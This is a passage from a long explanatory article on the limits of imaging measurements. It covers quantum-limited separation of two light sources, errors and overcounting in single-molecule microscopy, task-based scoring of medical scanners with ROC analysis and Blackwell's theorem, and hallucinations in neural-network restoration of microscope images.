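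Now suppose that the 1,000 photons come from two equally bright molecules 20 nm apart. The microscopist can still locate the centre of the combined spot to within about 2.5 nm, but the separation widens the spot only slightly. If *s* is the separation, the standard deviation grows from σ to √(σ² + *s*²/4), or from 78.0 to 78.6 nm in this case. With 1,000 photons, the random error in measuring the width is about 1.7 nm, much larger than this 0.6 nm increase.

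The information about a small separation *s* is about *N*·*s*²/(8σ⁴). In this example it is 1,000 × 20²/(8 × 78⁴), or about 0.00135 per square nanometre, so the error is at least about 27 nm, which is more than the 20 nm being measured. If the molecules were 10 nm apart, the minimum error would double to about 54 nm.

A biased estimate can get below this bound. A program that always reported a separation of zero would be off by only 20 nm here, but would be no more informative than the stuck detector. The image is almost as poor at showing whether there are two molecules at all. If a single molecule and a pair 20 nm apart were the only possibilities, and equally likely beforehand, the best test of the spot's width would be wrong about 43% of the time.

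### Sorting the light

A camera records only where photons land. *Quantum Theory of Superresolution for Two Incoherent Optical Point Sources* (Tsang, Nair and Lu, 2015) calculates the most information that any measurement allowed by quantum mechanics could extract from the same light. For the separation of two sources, this maximum is *N*/(4σ²), however close together they are. The minimum error is therefore 2σ/√*N*, or about 4.9 nm in the example. A camera would need about 30 times as many photons to reach the same error.

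They also described a measurement that can reach this bound if the position of the pair's centre is known. It sorts light by the shape of its wave. Light from a source exactly on the instrument's axis has a symmetrical wave. If the source is slightly to one side, the wave also has a small lopsided part, positive on one side and negative on the other. The instrument sends the two parts to different detectors. For a close pair centred on the axis, each photon has a chance of about *s*²/(16σ²) of reaching the detector for the lopsided part.

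In the example, that chance is about 0.4%, so about four of the 1,000 photons arrive there. The number varies randomly by about two either way, and counts of two, four and six correspond to separations of about 14, 20 and 24 nm. On a camera, these few photons land among all the others, whose random scatter hides them. Lvovsky and colleagues point out that processing the picture afterwards cannot remove this noise, because it is already in the data.

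Sorting is also much better for telling one molecule from two. A single molecule on the axis ideally sends nothing to the lopsided detector, so any photon there means there are two. The microscopist would miss the 20 nm pair only if no photon reached it, which would happen about 1.6% of the time. The 27 nm limit therefore comes from using a camera and not from the light, which sets the 4.9 nm limit.

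The sorter is poor at locating a molecule. A single molecule 10 nm off the axis would also send about four photons to the lopsided detector, so the counts could not distinguish it from a centred pair 20 nm apart. The microscopist needs to find the centre first, and a camera is good for that. According to Lvovsky and colleagues, when the sources are very close together and their centre is unknown, the best fixed plan is to spend half the measurement on each method.

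Sorting doesn't remove the diffraction limit for Abbe's original question either. If a grating fills the field of view and its lines are less than 186 nm apart, the light that gets through the lens carries no trace of the lines, so sorting it can't reveal them. Measuring the pair of molecules is easier because the microscopist already knows that there are at most two points and only has to find how far apart they are.

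Real dyes cause further trouble, because a molecule pointing along the microscope's axis emits lopsided light even when it is perfectly centred. Liu, Pani and colleagues (2026), in *Separation estimation of two freely rotating dipole emitters near the quantum limit*, simulated freely rotating dye molecules seen through a high-aperture lens. A sorter that only separated symmetrical from lopsided light was little better than a camera. Splitting the light first by polarisation, the direction in which its electric field vibrates, restored much of the sorter's advantage. Background light reduced that advantage, and a centring error of about half the spot's standard deviation removed it.

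In *Quantum-inspired super-resolution of fluorescent point-like sources*, Mitchell, Dhruva and colleagues (2024) had found the same problem and used a polarisation filter in an experiment with fluorescent beads. At a separation of 5 nm, they got about 17 times as much Fisher information as with ordinary imaging, enough to cut the minimum error about fourfold. In theory, the best possible measurement would have given more than 10,000 times as much. The beads were 40 nm wide, so their centres could not be 5 nm apart, and the group made each pair by combining images of one bead in two positions.

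Most earlier demonstrations used laser light made to imitate two independent sources, usually equally bright ones. Experiments in 2026 tackled harder versions of the problem:

- Grateau, Boeschoten and colleagues (2026), in *Multiparameter estimation for the superresolution of two incoherent sources*, estimated separation, centre and relative brightness together, using two sorters with one deliberately shifted.
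- Yilmaz, Bonsma-Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-Rayleigh Imaging of Unequal-Intensity Sources*, estimated the separation and relative brightness of unequal sources with a sixth of the error of direct imaging. Their error was about 50% above the quantum limit.
- Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-robust discrimination of incoherent point sources with spatial-mode demultiplexing*, distinguished one source from two at close to the quantum limit, even with background light at 11% of the signal per pixel.

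A cell, however, may contain thousands of labelled molecules in an unknown arrangement. Mitchell and colleagues expect established super-resolution methods to remain better when little is known about the scene in advance.

### Lighting one molecule at a time

The most common of those established methods, single-molecule localisation microscopy, avoids the need to separate overlapping spots. Its labels switch on and off at random, so only a few are lit in any one frame. Software finds the centre of each spot and combines the positions from thousands of frames into a map. *Eight years of single-molecule localization microscopy* (2014) explains that this works as long as the molecules lit at the same time are more than about half a wavelength apart.

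Switching the molecules on one at a time replaces one question about separation with two questions about location. Suppose two molecules 20 nm apart light up in turn and give 500 photons each. The microscopist can locate each one to within 78/√500, or about 3.5 nm, and the error in the distance between them is √2 times that, or about 4.9 nm. Ideal sorting gives the same error from the same number of photons, with both molecules lit at once. However, the switching method needs special labels and is often too slow to follow moving objects.

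Real localisation errors are also larger than the formulas predict. Brenlla, Deen and Annibale (2025), in *Single-molecule localization microscopy error is sensor dependent and larger than theory predicts*, fixed fluorescent beads to glass and measured the distances between them in 1,000 successive frames. The distances varied more than a standard formula predicted, by a factor that depended on the camera:

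| Camera | Measured error divided by predicted error |
|---|---|
| Newer sCMOS | About 1.1 |
| Newer EMCCD | About 1.5 |
| Older EMCCD, signal amplification off | About 1.9 |
| Older EMCCD, signal amplification on | About 2.4 |

An error that should be 2.5 nm could therefore be anywhere from 2.7 to 6 nm. Brenlla and colleagues recommend that each laboratory measure this ratio on its own microscope. Shared errors cancel out, as they do with the two radiometric dates. Drift of the whole sample therefore does not affect the test, but the test would also miss any other error that shifted every bead equally.

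*Modern RNA Quantification Methods* (2026) describes other methods that get past the diffraction limit by switching labels on and off, swelling the sample to move its molecules apart, or illuminating it with interference patterns. In DNA-PAINT, short DNA strands carrying a dye bind briefly to matching strands on the target. *Super-resolution imaging in whole cells and tissues via DNA-PAINT* (2025) reports resolving sites 6 nm apart on a test object made of DNA. *MINSTED nanoscopy enters the Ångström localization range* (2022) reports localisation on the scale of tenths of a nanometre. However, these methods locate the dye rather than its target, and the antibody that often connects a dye to a protein is about 10 nm long.

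### Do two proteins touch?

Biologists often want to know whether two proteins bind to each other in a cell. A common approach is to label one red and the other green and look for places where the colours overlap (colocalisation). *How to prove the existence of metabolons?* (2017) states that overlap in an ordinary confocal microscope shows only that both proteins were somewhere in the same volume of about 200 by 200 by 600 nm.

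An example with invented numbers shows how often that could happen by chance. If two proteins do not interact and each has ten copies per cubic micrometre, scattered at random, the blurred volume of 0.024 cubic micrometres around any red molecule will contain at least one green molecule about 21% of the time. The chance that a green molecule lies within 10 nm of the red one is about 1 in 24,000. With more copies, or with both proteins confined to the same small compartment, nearly every spot could overlap without any binding. Chemical fixation can add to the problem by moving proteins before imaging.

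Finer resolution reduces chance overlap, but it may not show whether two proteins are bound. *Fluorescence colocalization microscopy analysis can be improved by combining object‐recognition with pixel‐intensity‐correlation* (2016) notes that even a super-resolution blur of about 30 nm is larger than most protein complexes. Colocalisation is more reliable for ruling out binding. If both labels work and the two proteins never appear in the same place, they are very probably not bound in that cell.

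A better test for contact is fluorescence resonance energy transfer, or FRET. One protein carries a donor dye and the other an acceptor. When the donor absorbs light, it can pass the energy directly to a nearby acceptor, dimming the donor. The share of energy transferred is 1/(1 + (*r*/*R*)⁶), where *r* is the distance between the dyes and *R* is the distance at which half the energy is transferred. If *R* is 5 nm, the share is about 98% at 2.5 nm, 50% at 5 nm and less than 2% at 10 nm. The microscope's image is still blurred, but the signal depends on energy transfer, which works only over a few nanometres.

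In *Novel approach for accurate tissue-based protein colocalization and proximity microscopy*, Lutz, Schwaiger and colleagues (2017) applied FRET to proteins involved in brain diseases. They warn that colocalisation can produce "striking false-positive results". In human brain tissue, FRET showed that the proteins they tested interacted rarely or not at all. A second method, which detects pairs of antibodies that are close together, supported this.

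The absence of a FRET signal is weaker evidence against binding than its presence is for it. Bound proteins may give no signal because their dyes are on opposite sides of the complex, more than 10 nm apart, or point in directions that prevent energy transfer. A laboratory can check for this by testing the same dyes on two proteins known to bind. A signal shows only that the dyes were very close, which in a crowded membrane can happen without binding.

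### How many molecules are there?

Localisation microscopy detects molecules one at a time, but it can overcount them, because a label that goes dark may light up again later and the software will then record a second molecule. *Progress in quantitative single-molecule localization microscopy* (2014) describes experiments on mEos2, a widely used fluorescent protein, held still in a gel. About half of the molecules lit up again at least once, which could double the count. Another label, paGFP, did so less often, and a third, Dronpa, more often.

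In a simple model that gives this doubling, a molecule has an even chance of returning each time it goes dark, so it appears 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times on average. One molecule in eight will appear at least four times, all within a few nanometres. A thousand molecules spread out singly would therefore produce about 125 apparent clusters of four or more. *From single molecules to life* (2016) warns that researchers tend to mistake these for real protein clusters.

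Other faults make the count too low. *Quantitative Single-Molecule Localization Microscopy* (2023) lists incomplete labelling, labels that never switch on, and labels that burn out too early. These can partly cancel the effect of blinking. If only 60 of 100 proteins carry a working label and each label appears twice because of blinking, the software will count 120. Without blinking, it would count 60, which is further from the true number of 100.

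One remedy is to merge appearances at the same place if the dark gap between them is shorter than a chosen cutoff. *Quantitative Photo Activated Localization Microscopy* (2011) shows that the choice of cutoff can turn an overcount into an undercount, since a short cutoff leaves repeats in and a long one merges neighbouring molecules. The study counted at many cutoffs and fitted an equation for blinking to the results. It used this method to estimate how many β2 adrenergic receptors, which respond to adrenaline, are on the surface of human cells.

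In *Unscrambling fluorophore blinking for comprehensive cluster detection via photoactivated localization microscopy*, Platzer, Rossboth and colleagues (2020) measured the blinking of four labels separately and found cycles lasting several seconds, so a threshold of a fraction of a second would miss many repeats. They then used these measurements to correct their search for clusters. Such a correction is reliable only to the extent that the label blinks in the cell as it did in the calibration sample.

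Even with perfect calibration, the percentage error is larger for a single spot than for a large region. In the even-chance model, 100 molecules produce about 200 ± 14 appearances, so halving the total gives an estimate of 100 ± 7 molecules. Two molecules produce about 4 ± 2 appearances, which gives an estimate of 2 ± 1. The same correction can therefore give the average density of a protein to within 7% but leave it unclear whether a particular spot contains one molecule or three.

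Some questions can be answered without correcting for overcounting. In *Accurate Construction of Photoactivated Localization Microscopy (PALM) Images for Quantitative Measurements*, Coltharp, Kessler and Xiao (2012) used real and simulated images to test how overcounting affects different measurements. They found that the sizes of structures and the relative densities of molecules were still reliable, but absolute densities were not. Comparing densities works for the same reason as comparing bacteria grown with and without diaphorin, as long as the label blinks equally often in both regions. A drug that made the label blink more, for example, could appear to have increased the amount of protein.

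## Medical scanners: one machine scored on different tasks

Doctors may use one scanner to look for tumours, measure them, and decide whether a bright spot is one lesion or two. Image scientists therefore define image quality by how well a stated observer can use the image to perform a stated task. Under this definition a scanner has no single quality score, and which of two scanners is better can depend on the task.

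### Tasks and observers

Barrett, Myers and colleagues (2015), in *Task-based measures of image quality and their relation to radiation dose*, argue that the only rigorous way to define the quality of a medical image is by how well an observer can perform a task with it. A task is the specific decision or estimate the image is used for. Classification tasks sort patients into groups, such as those with and without a tumour. Estimation tasks estimate a quantity, such as a tumour's volume. The observer could be a radiologist, a computer program or a mathematical rule. Each score applies to a combination of scanner, task, observer and group of patients.

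Asking people how good the images look, or calculating a general measure such as the signal-to-noise ratio, would be easier, but either can rank images wrongly. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Jensen and colleagues of CT scans of the liver. Three readers gave an average of 3.6 out of 5 to low-dose images reconstructed with AI, and 3.4 to ordinary standard-dose images. The low-dose images also had a better signal-to-noise ratio in the tumours. But the readers found only 136 of 161 metastases (secondary tumours) in them, compared with 159 in the standard images. The two sets of images differed in both dose and software, so the study can't show which caused the extra misses.

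Report 54 from the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements (ICRU) proposes measuring task performance in two stages. The first measures how well the best possible decision-maker would do with the raw data. The second measures how well observers do with the displayed image. A scanner can do well at the first stage and badly at the second if its data contain the answer but people can't see it in the image.

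### Scoring a detection task

Suppose the task is to decide whether a scan contains a tumour. The observer gives each scan a score and reports a tumour if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more tumours but produces more false alarms. For every possible threshold, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of tumours detected against the share of healthy patients wrongly reported as having one.

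The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect observer and 0.5 for one who guesses. Myers explains in *Image Quality*, a set of tutorial slides, that the area is also the chance that an observer shown two scans, one with a tumour and one without, will pick the one with the tumour.

If the scores follow a bell curve in each group, the area depends only on how far apart the two curves are. Let SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio of the scores, be the difference between the two average scores divided by their standard deviation. (If the groups differ in spread, the divisor is the square root of their average variance.) Then

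area = Φ(SNR/√2),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. The √2 appears because picking between two scans involves random error from both, as comparing two radiometric dates did. An SNR of 1 gives an area of 0.76, and an SNR of 2 gives 0.92.

### The ideal observer and the Hotelling observer

The ideal observer is the mathematical rule that detects the most tumours at any given rate of false alarms. For each scan, it divides the probability of the data if there were a tumour by their probability if there were none. Processing the data, for example by restoring the image on a computer, can help a person, but it can't raise the ideal observer's score, because the rule could already include the same processing.

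Using the ideal observer requires knowing the probability of every possible set of data, which researchers rarely do for real patients. A common substitute is the Hotelling observer, named after the statistician Harold Hotelling. It multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results, choosing the weights that make the SNR as large as possible. To find them, researchers need to know only two things. One is Δ*s*, the list of average differences that the tumour makes to the measurements. The other is *K*, the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how much each pair varies together. The best weights are *K*⁻¹Δ*s*, and they give

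SNR² = Δ*s*ᵀ *K*⁻¹ Δ*s*.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and a small tumour adds 1 to the left pixel and nothing to the right. If the noise in the two pixels is independent, the right pixel doesn't help detect the tumour. SNR² is 1, and the area under the ROC curve is 0.76.

Suppose the surrounding tissue makes the two pixels brighten and darken together, with a correlation of 0.8. The small tumour becomes easier to detect, because the Hotelling observer subtracts 0.8 times the right pixel from the left one, which cancels much of the variation they share. SNR² rises to 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, and the area rises to 0.88. But a larger tumour that adds 1 to both pixels becomes harder to detect, because a patch of bright tissue looks just like the tumour. SNR² falls from 2 to 1.1, and the area from 0.84 to 0.77.

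When the data follow bell curves and the tumour changes only their averages, the Hotelling observer is also the ideal observer. In other cases it is only the best rule that uses a weighted sum, and it can still perform poorly. If a tumour could be anywhere in the image, the average difference is spread thinly over every pixel, so the observer does little more than add up the total brightness. The remedy Barrett and colleagues describe is to move the weights across the image and take the highest score.

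*K* has to include differences between patients as well as noise in the scanner. A higher radiation dose reduces the relative noise from counting photons, but it doesn't reduce the differences in anatomy between patients. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise against judging scanners by how well they show a known object in a uniform water tank. That test leaves out variation in anatomy, so its conclusions about dose don't carry over to patients.

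There are some questions that no observer can answer from a scanner's data, however high the dose. Every scanner has a null space, which consists of differences between objects that don't affect its average data. The grating with lines too fine for the light microscope was an example. If a quantity depends on something in the null space, no method can estimate it without bias for every object. Barrett and colleagues note that this is nearly always true of the amount of material in a single voxel, one of the small cubes in a three-dimensional image, because a scanner doesn't capture the fine detail of the cube's sharp edges. The same data may still give a good estimate for a larger region with softer edges.

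### Two gamma cameras

A gamma camera makes images of a radioactive tracer inside a patient. A lens can't easily focus gamma rays, so the camera uses a collimator, a thick metal plate full of narrow holes that let through only rays travelling in the right direction. *Review of SPECT collimator selection, optimization, and fabrication* (Van Audenhaege, Van Holen and colleagues, 2015) reports that typically between one in 10,000 and one in 100 of the emitted photons get through. Its formulas imply that doubling the width of the holes doubles the collimator's blur and, if the walls between the holes are thin, roughly quadruples the number of photons that get through.

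Suppose camera A has narrow holes and camera B has holes twice as wide, and, to keep the mathematics simple, that each records positions along a line instead of across a flat image. Let *S* be the camera's sensitivity, the share of photons it detects, and *W* the width of its point spread function, or blur. Assume the blur is bell-shaped and the source is weak and sits on a flat background of known brightness. Nearly all the noise then comes from counting background photons, and its variance at each position is proportional to *S*. Because the noise at different positions is independent, the Hotelling formula reduces to squaring the signal at each position, dividing by the variance there, and adding the results.

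For detecting a spot, the calculation has three steps:

1. The camera collects an amount of signal proportional to *S* and spreads it over a width *W*, so the height of the spot is proportional to *S*/*W*.
2. Squaring the height and adding it up over the width gives (*S*/*W*)² × *W*, or *S*²/*W*.
3. Dividing by the noise variance, which is proportional to *S*, gives SNR² proportional to *S*/*W*.

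When the task is to tell one spot from a close pair with the same total brightness, the signal is the difference between the two images. The pair appears as a slightly lower and wider spot. If the pair are a small distance *d* apart, the height of the difference is proportional to (*S*/*W*) × (*d*/*W*)². Squaring this, summing over the width and dividing by *S* gives SNR² proportional to *S*·*d*⁴/*W*⁵, so blur reduces performance far more on this task than on detection.

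Camera B has four times the sensitivity and twice the blur. Its SNR² is therefore 4/2 = 2 times camera A's for detection, but only 4/32, or one-eighth, of camera A's for separation. Suppose the sources are just strong enough for camera A to have an SNR of 2 on both tasks. (The source in the separation task has to be much brighter.)

| Task | SNR², camera A | Area, camera A | SNR², camera B | Area, camera B |
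|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a spot? | 4 | 0.92 | 8 | 0.98 |
| One spot or two? | 4 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

An observer choosing between two images from camera B would pick the wrong one about 2% of the time in the detection task and 31% of the time in the separation task. With camera A, the error rate would be about 8% in both tasks. Longer scans would reduce these errors, because SNR² is proportional to the number of photons. Camera A would need twice the scanning time to match camera B at detection, while camera B would need eight times the scanning time to match camera A at separation.

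Averaging the two areas wouldn't settle which camera is better, because the weighted average depends on how often a hospital performs each task. Camera B has the higher average only if detection makes up more than about 80% of the work.

The figures also depend on the assumptions. In an ordinary flat image, SNR² for detecting a single point is proportional to *S*/*W*², so the cameras would tie. Camera B would still do better at detecting a lesion with some width of its own, because wider holes don't widen the lesion itself. If the lesion is bell-shaped and as wide as camera A's blur, camera B's SNR² is 1.6 times camera A's. The shape of the blur also matters, because if each camera turned a point on the line into a uniform band with sharp edges, SNR² for separating a close pair would be proportional to *S*/*W*², and the cameras would tie at that task.

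Real collimators involve the same trade-off. Van Audenhaege and colleagues write that fine resolution generally matters more for scans of small animals than for most whole-body scans of people, while sensitivity generally matters more for heart scans timed to the heartbeat.

### The best aperture depends on the background

Kyle Myers, Harrison Barrett and two colleagues published a calculation in 1990 in which the best camera design depended on both the task and the tissue around the lesion. They studied cameras with an adjustable aperture, where a larger opening admits more photons but blurs the image. The tasks were to detect a bell-shaped spot and to tell one such spot from two. They represented the varying tissue with Jannick Rolland's mathematical model of a lumpy background.

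| Task | Known, flat background | Varying background |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a spot | Larger apertures are better | The best aperture is matched to the size of the spot |
| One spot or two? | There is a best size, beyond which performance falls | The best aperture is smaller still |

Someone who tested only detection on a flat background would have recommended a large aperture, which was the wrong choice for the other three cases. A likely reason is that natural lumps in the background can resemble lesions. Collecting more photons makes the lumps clearer too, so the observer needs finer resolution to distinguish them from lesions by shape.

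Separating two sources doesn't always favour a small aperture, though. In *Efficient utilization of aperture and detector by optimal coding*, Myers, Wagner and colleagues (1989) calculated how well an ideal observer could tell one source from two, assuming that the background and the sources' width and separation were known exactly. Performance kept improving as a simple open aperture got larger. They cautioned that apertures needed testing on more realistic tasks, with variable lesions and backgrounds, before the results could be clinically relevant.

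Allowing less error has a similar effect to changing the task. If observers have to locate a lesion as well as detect it, the more accurately they must locate it, the smaller the best pinhole is.

### When one instrument is better for every question

Some instruments are better than others whatever the question. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if it allows results at least as good for every possible decision and every way of weighing mistakes. According to Blackwell's theorem, this is true exactly when someone could produce the other experiment's data by randomly altering the first one's, using only the first one's data.

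QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has a numerical example that works well as a medical test. Suppose people with a disease get a high reading 60% of the time, a medium one 30% of the time and a low one 10% of the time. For people without the disease, the figures are reversed. A clinic could toss a coin to turn each medium reading into a high or a low one. This cruder test would give a high reading to 75% of people with the disease and 25% of people without it.

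A clinic with the original test can always do at least as well as a clinic with the cruder one, because it can toss the coin itself and then copy the other clinic's decisions. This proves one half of the theorem. The harder half is that if one instrument's data can't be turned into the other's in this way, the other instrument is better for some decision. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for cases with two possible states of the world. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with extending the result to all experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and then removes that restriction.

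The theorem helps explain why neither of the two cameras is better for every question. If two cameras have the same blur but one detects more photons, the owner of the more sensitive camera can imitate the other by discarding photons at random. If they detect the same number of photons but one has a narrower bell-shaped blur, the owner of the sharper camera can imitate the other by shifting each photon a random distance. Improving either sensitivity or blur while the other stays the same is therefore an improvement for every question. Camera B is more sensitive but has more blur, so neither camera's data can be made from the other's.

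Two instruments can also be impossible to rank when neither makes random errors. Suppose each patient is equally likely to have no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Scanner X shows whether there is a lesion but not which kind. Scanner Y responds only to malignant lesions.

| State of the patient | Scanner X | Scanner Y |
|---|---|---|
| No lesion | Clear | Clear |
| Benign lesion | Lesion | Clear |
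| Malignant lesion | Lesion | Malignant |

Scanner Y's data can't be produced by processing scanner X's. Scanner X gives the same reading for benign and malignant lesions, and adding noise to identical readings can't separate them. Scanner X's data can't be produced from scanner Y's either, because scanner Y gives the same reading for patients with a benign lesion and patients with none.

Scanner X is always right about whether the patient has a lesion, while scanner Y is right two-thirds of the time at best. For whether the patient has a malignant lesion, the figures are reversed. Each scanner alone allows a right answer about which of the three states the patient is in two-thirds of the time, so anyone who tested them only on that question would think them equally good. Used together, they identify all three states without error.

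Even when there are only two states, a single figure may not be enough to compare two instruments. Blackwell (1953) shows that the comparison then depends on the rates of the two kinds of error, which an ROC curve displays. One instrument is at least as good for every decision if its ideal observer's curve is never below the other's. But curves with the same area can cross. Suppose one test detects half of all tumours and never gives a false alarm, while another detects every tumour but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients. Both have an area of 0.75. Among 1,000 people, of whom 10 have a tumour, the first test misses five tumours and the second gives 495 false alarms. The second might suit a screening programme in which an alarm leads to a cheap follow-up test, but not one in which it leads straight to surgery.

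Because Blackwell's requirement covers every possible decision, it leaves many pairs of instruments unranked. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) proposes two less demanding rankings, which apply to choices between two actions and to problems that combine such choices. These rankings can rank more pairs because they cover fewer decisions.

The theorem also assumes that people can make full use of the data, which they often can't. The raw data from a three-dimensional ultrasound scanner are at least as informative, in Blackwell's sense, as any picture a computer makes from them, but almost nobody could interpret the data without the picture.

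### Too many tasks and too many observers

The main objection to task-based assessment is that it is impractical. The National Academies' *IDR Team Summary 2*, which records the discussions of two groups of imaging scientists, lists several difficulties. Nobody can predict every future use of an image. Human observers draw on experience and information outside the image, both of which are hard to model. People trained on noisy images can do worse when the images improve. Often nobody knows the right answer for real objects, so the observer's answers can't be checked. A good average score may also hide failures on the unusual cases that matter most.

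Researchers have made the most progress on modelling human observers. People are poor at the kind of subtraction that the Hotelling observer performed on the two pixels, so the standard formula overestimates what they can do in some images. Myers and Barrett changed the model so that it first passes the image through a few channels, each responding to detail of a certain coarseness, as cells in the human visual system do. Barrett and colleagues report that this model could account for the existing data on how well people detected objects in tomographic images, which a computer builds from views at many angles. Craig Abbey later found that the model correctly predicted the faintest signal people could detect over a very wide range of radiation doses. Yu and colleagues scanned an artificial torso containing rods of three sizes and found that people's scores correlated highly with those of a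 model with 60 channels.

These results are good evidence that the model can stand in for people looking for a simple object in a known place, but weaker evidence that it can stand in for a radiologist searching a whole scan for something unexpected. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, a 2026 paper on lesions in unknown locations, notes that the channelised model is limited in such searches and compares other models with human performance. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) measures how much information about a task a given class of observers can access, instead of assuming an ideal observer.

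Simulation can provide known answers where they are lacking and reduce the cost of testing. Barrett and colleagues describe a study by Young and colleagues that used 1,000 computer-generated breasts to compare designs for tomosynthesis, a technique that combines X-ray images from several angles. The researchers knew where every simulated lesion was and could repeat the comparison without exposing anyone to radiation. The results apply to patients only to the extent that the simulated breasts vary as real ones do.

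Users don't always need to know exactly which tasks they will perform or how serious each mistake would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest choosing reasonable values and varying them to see whether the ranking of the scanners changes. For example, a hospital choosing between cameras A and B on their average areas would need to know only whether detection makes up more or less than about 80% of its work. Where the ranking does change, the National Academies groups suggest scanners with settings users can adjust for each task, or designs that do reasonably well on a range of tasks but may not be the best for any of them.

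One of the groups also suggested making images represent the object as accurately as possible, since someone may later use them for an unforeseen purpose. This is sensible when an improvement has no drawback, such as reducing blur without losing photons. It doesn't help with a choice like the one between cameras A and B, because camera A's images are sharper and camera B's are less noisy. To measure overall accuracy, someone has to decide how much blur is as bad as a given amount of noise, and the two-camera example shows that the answer depends on the task.

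Delfino and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration explain that many imaging devices enter the American market with approval for very general uses, based on laboratory measurements and overall judgements of image quality. Manufacturers can submit evidence to support a claim about a specific task, but testing every possible task would be too burdensome. Doctors therefore can't assume that anyone has tested an approved scanner for the question they want to answer.

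## Microscope images restored by neural networks

Fluorescence microscopes have a trade-off like the one between the two gamma cameras. Bright light gives a clear image but bleaches the dyes and can damage living cells, while dim light does less harm but makes the image noisy. Many laboratories now take dim images and clean them up with a neural network, a program whose many adjustable numbers are set by training on examples. Some of what a restored image shows comes from the specimen and some from the training examples, and viewers often can't tell which by looking.

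### Training on pairs of images

Weigert, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Content-Aware Image Restoration*, introduced an early and influential method called CARE. One of their subjects was a flatworm whose muscles flinch in bright laser light even under anaesthetic. At a laser power that kept the flinching acceptable, the images were too noisy to interpret. The group got around this in four steps:

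1. They chemically fixed some worms and imaged the same tissue at low and high laser power, which gave them pairs of poor and good images.
2. They fed the poor images to the network and compared its output with the good ones, pixel by pixel.
3. They adjusted the network's numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeated this many times.
4. They ran the finished network on new, dim images of living worms.

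The restorations were good even with 60 times less light. But the group could measure the errors only on fixed worms, because they couldn't get a bright reference image of a living one. Using the network on living worms assumes that they look enough like fixed ones, but fixation can move proteins and fold membranes.

CARE also improved some measurements. In flour beetle embryos, a program's outlines of cell nuclei scored 0.65 out of 1 for agreement with an expert's after restoration, compared with 0.47 after an older kind of denoising. In fruit fly embryos, sharpening the images along the microscope's axis cut the share of wrongly identified nuclei from 1.7% to 0.2%.

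The group had no sharp images along that axis to train on, so they took slices in the direction the microscope resolves well, blurred them by computer, and trained the network to undo the blurring. They acknowledge that this assumes the structures of interest appear in every orientation. A biologist who wanted to know whether cells were stretched along the axis would be relying partly on that assumption.

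Some methods need no clean images. Noise2Void hides a pixel in a noisy image and trains a network to predict it from the pixels around it. Li, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Image Restoration* that this works because neighbouring pixels of a specimen tend to look alike, while the noise is often independent from one pixel to the next. A real structure only one pixel wide could therefore look just like noise.

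### An instrument that records only a total

Suppose an instrument looks at a picture made of two pixels but records only their sum, and the reading is 10. The pictures (5, 5), (9, 1) and (1, 9) all give this reading. The instrument's null space consists of every change that adds to one pixel what it takes from the other. The uneven picture can be split into two parts:

(9, 1) = (5, 5) + (4, −4).

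The reading determines the first part. The second part adds up to zero, so the instrument can't detect it.

Given a reading of 10, a network trained on evenly lit pictures returns (5, 5). The total comes from the data, since a reading of 14 would have produced (7, 7), but this network returns equal sides whatever the reading, so their equality comes from training alone. If the true picture is (9, 1), someone relying on the restored picture would answer "What is the total?" correctly and "Is the left side brighter?" incorrectly. A network trained on pictures with a much brighter left side could return (9, 1) from the same reading.

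Training can still make the second answer right most of the time. If 95% of specimens are brighter on the left, a network that always returns a brighter left side is right 95% of the time. But like the stuck detector, it would have given the same answer for a specimen that was brighter on the right. Its output is therefore no evidence that a particular specimen is brighter on the left, and biologists are often looking for the exceptions.

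The kind of mistake a network makes also depends on how errors are scored during training. Suppose half the training pictures are (9, 1) and half are (1, 9). A network trained to minimise the average squared error returns (5, 5), a picture that never occurs. It is off by 4 in each pixel every time, for an average squared error of 16. Always returning (9, 1) would be right half the time and off by 8 in each pixel the other half, for an average of 32.

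A network trained to produce realistic pictures would return (9, 1) or (1, 9) instead. Its output would always correctly show that the two sides differ, which the first network's output would never do. Neither output would let a viewer identify the brighter side more reliably than by guessing.

In real microscopes, many differences reach the data but are too faint to recover from the noise. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) defines a generalised null space that includes these differences as well as those that don't reach the data at all. A network has to rely largely on its training to show any of these differences.

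### Familiar letters in a new word

A hallucination is a false structure that comes from what the network learned in training and not from the data. In *Applications, Promises, and Pitfalls of Deep Learning for Fluorescence Image Reconstruction*, Belthangady and Royer (2019) consider hallucinations the most serious problem with using such networks for discovery. They add that a network's mistakes can look more plausible than those of older algorithms.

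To see whether a network can reveal something absent from its training examples, they had one restore a badly degraded image of the old English word "Witenagemot". They trained it on different sets of characters, none of which included the word:

| Training examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Three-letter strings from common English words | Restored the word |
| The same, without the letters "a" and "e" | Failed on those letters |
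| 6,000 Chinese characters | Produced false characters |
| Half Chinese and half Latin characters | Recovered the word, but with Chinese strokes on some letters |

The network could therefore show a new arrangement of familiar parts but not unfamiliar parts. Similarly, a network trained on ordinary protein filaments might correctly show them crossing in a new pattern, but its picture of a new kind of filament would be much less trustworthy. The last result also shows that adding more varied examples can introduce new errors. A test on one word can't show how often any of this happens in cells.

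Weigert and colleagues found few hallucinations in their own images. The clearest ones appeared when the new images had a very different resolution from the training images, which contained distinctive structures that varied little. Otherwise they saw similar errors only in very rare cases, where a structure was too dim to show up in the input or background noise resembled a faint structure. But someone searching for faint structures would be working with these cases, so an error that is rare across all images could be common in that search.

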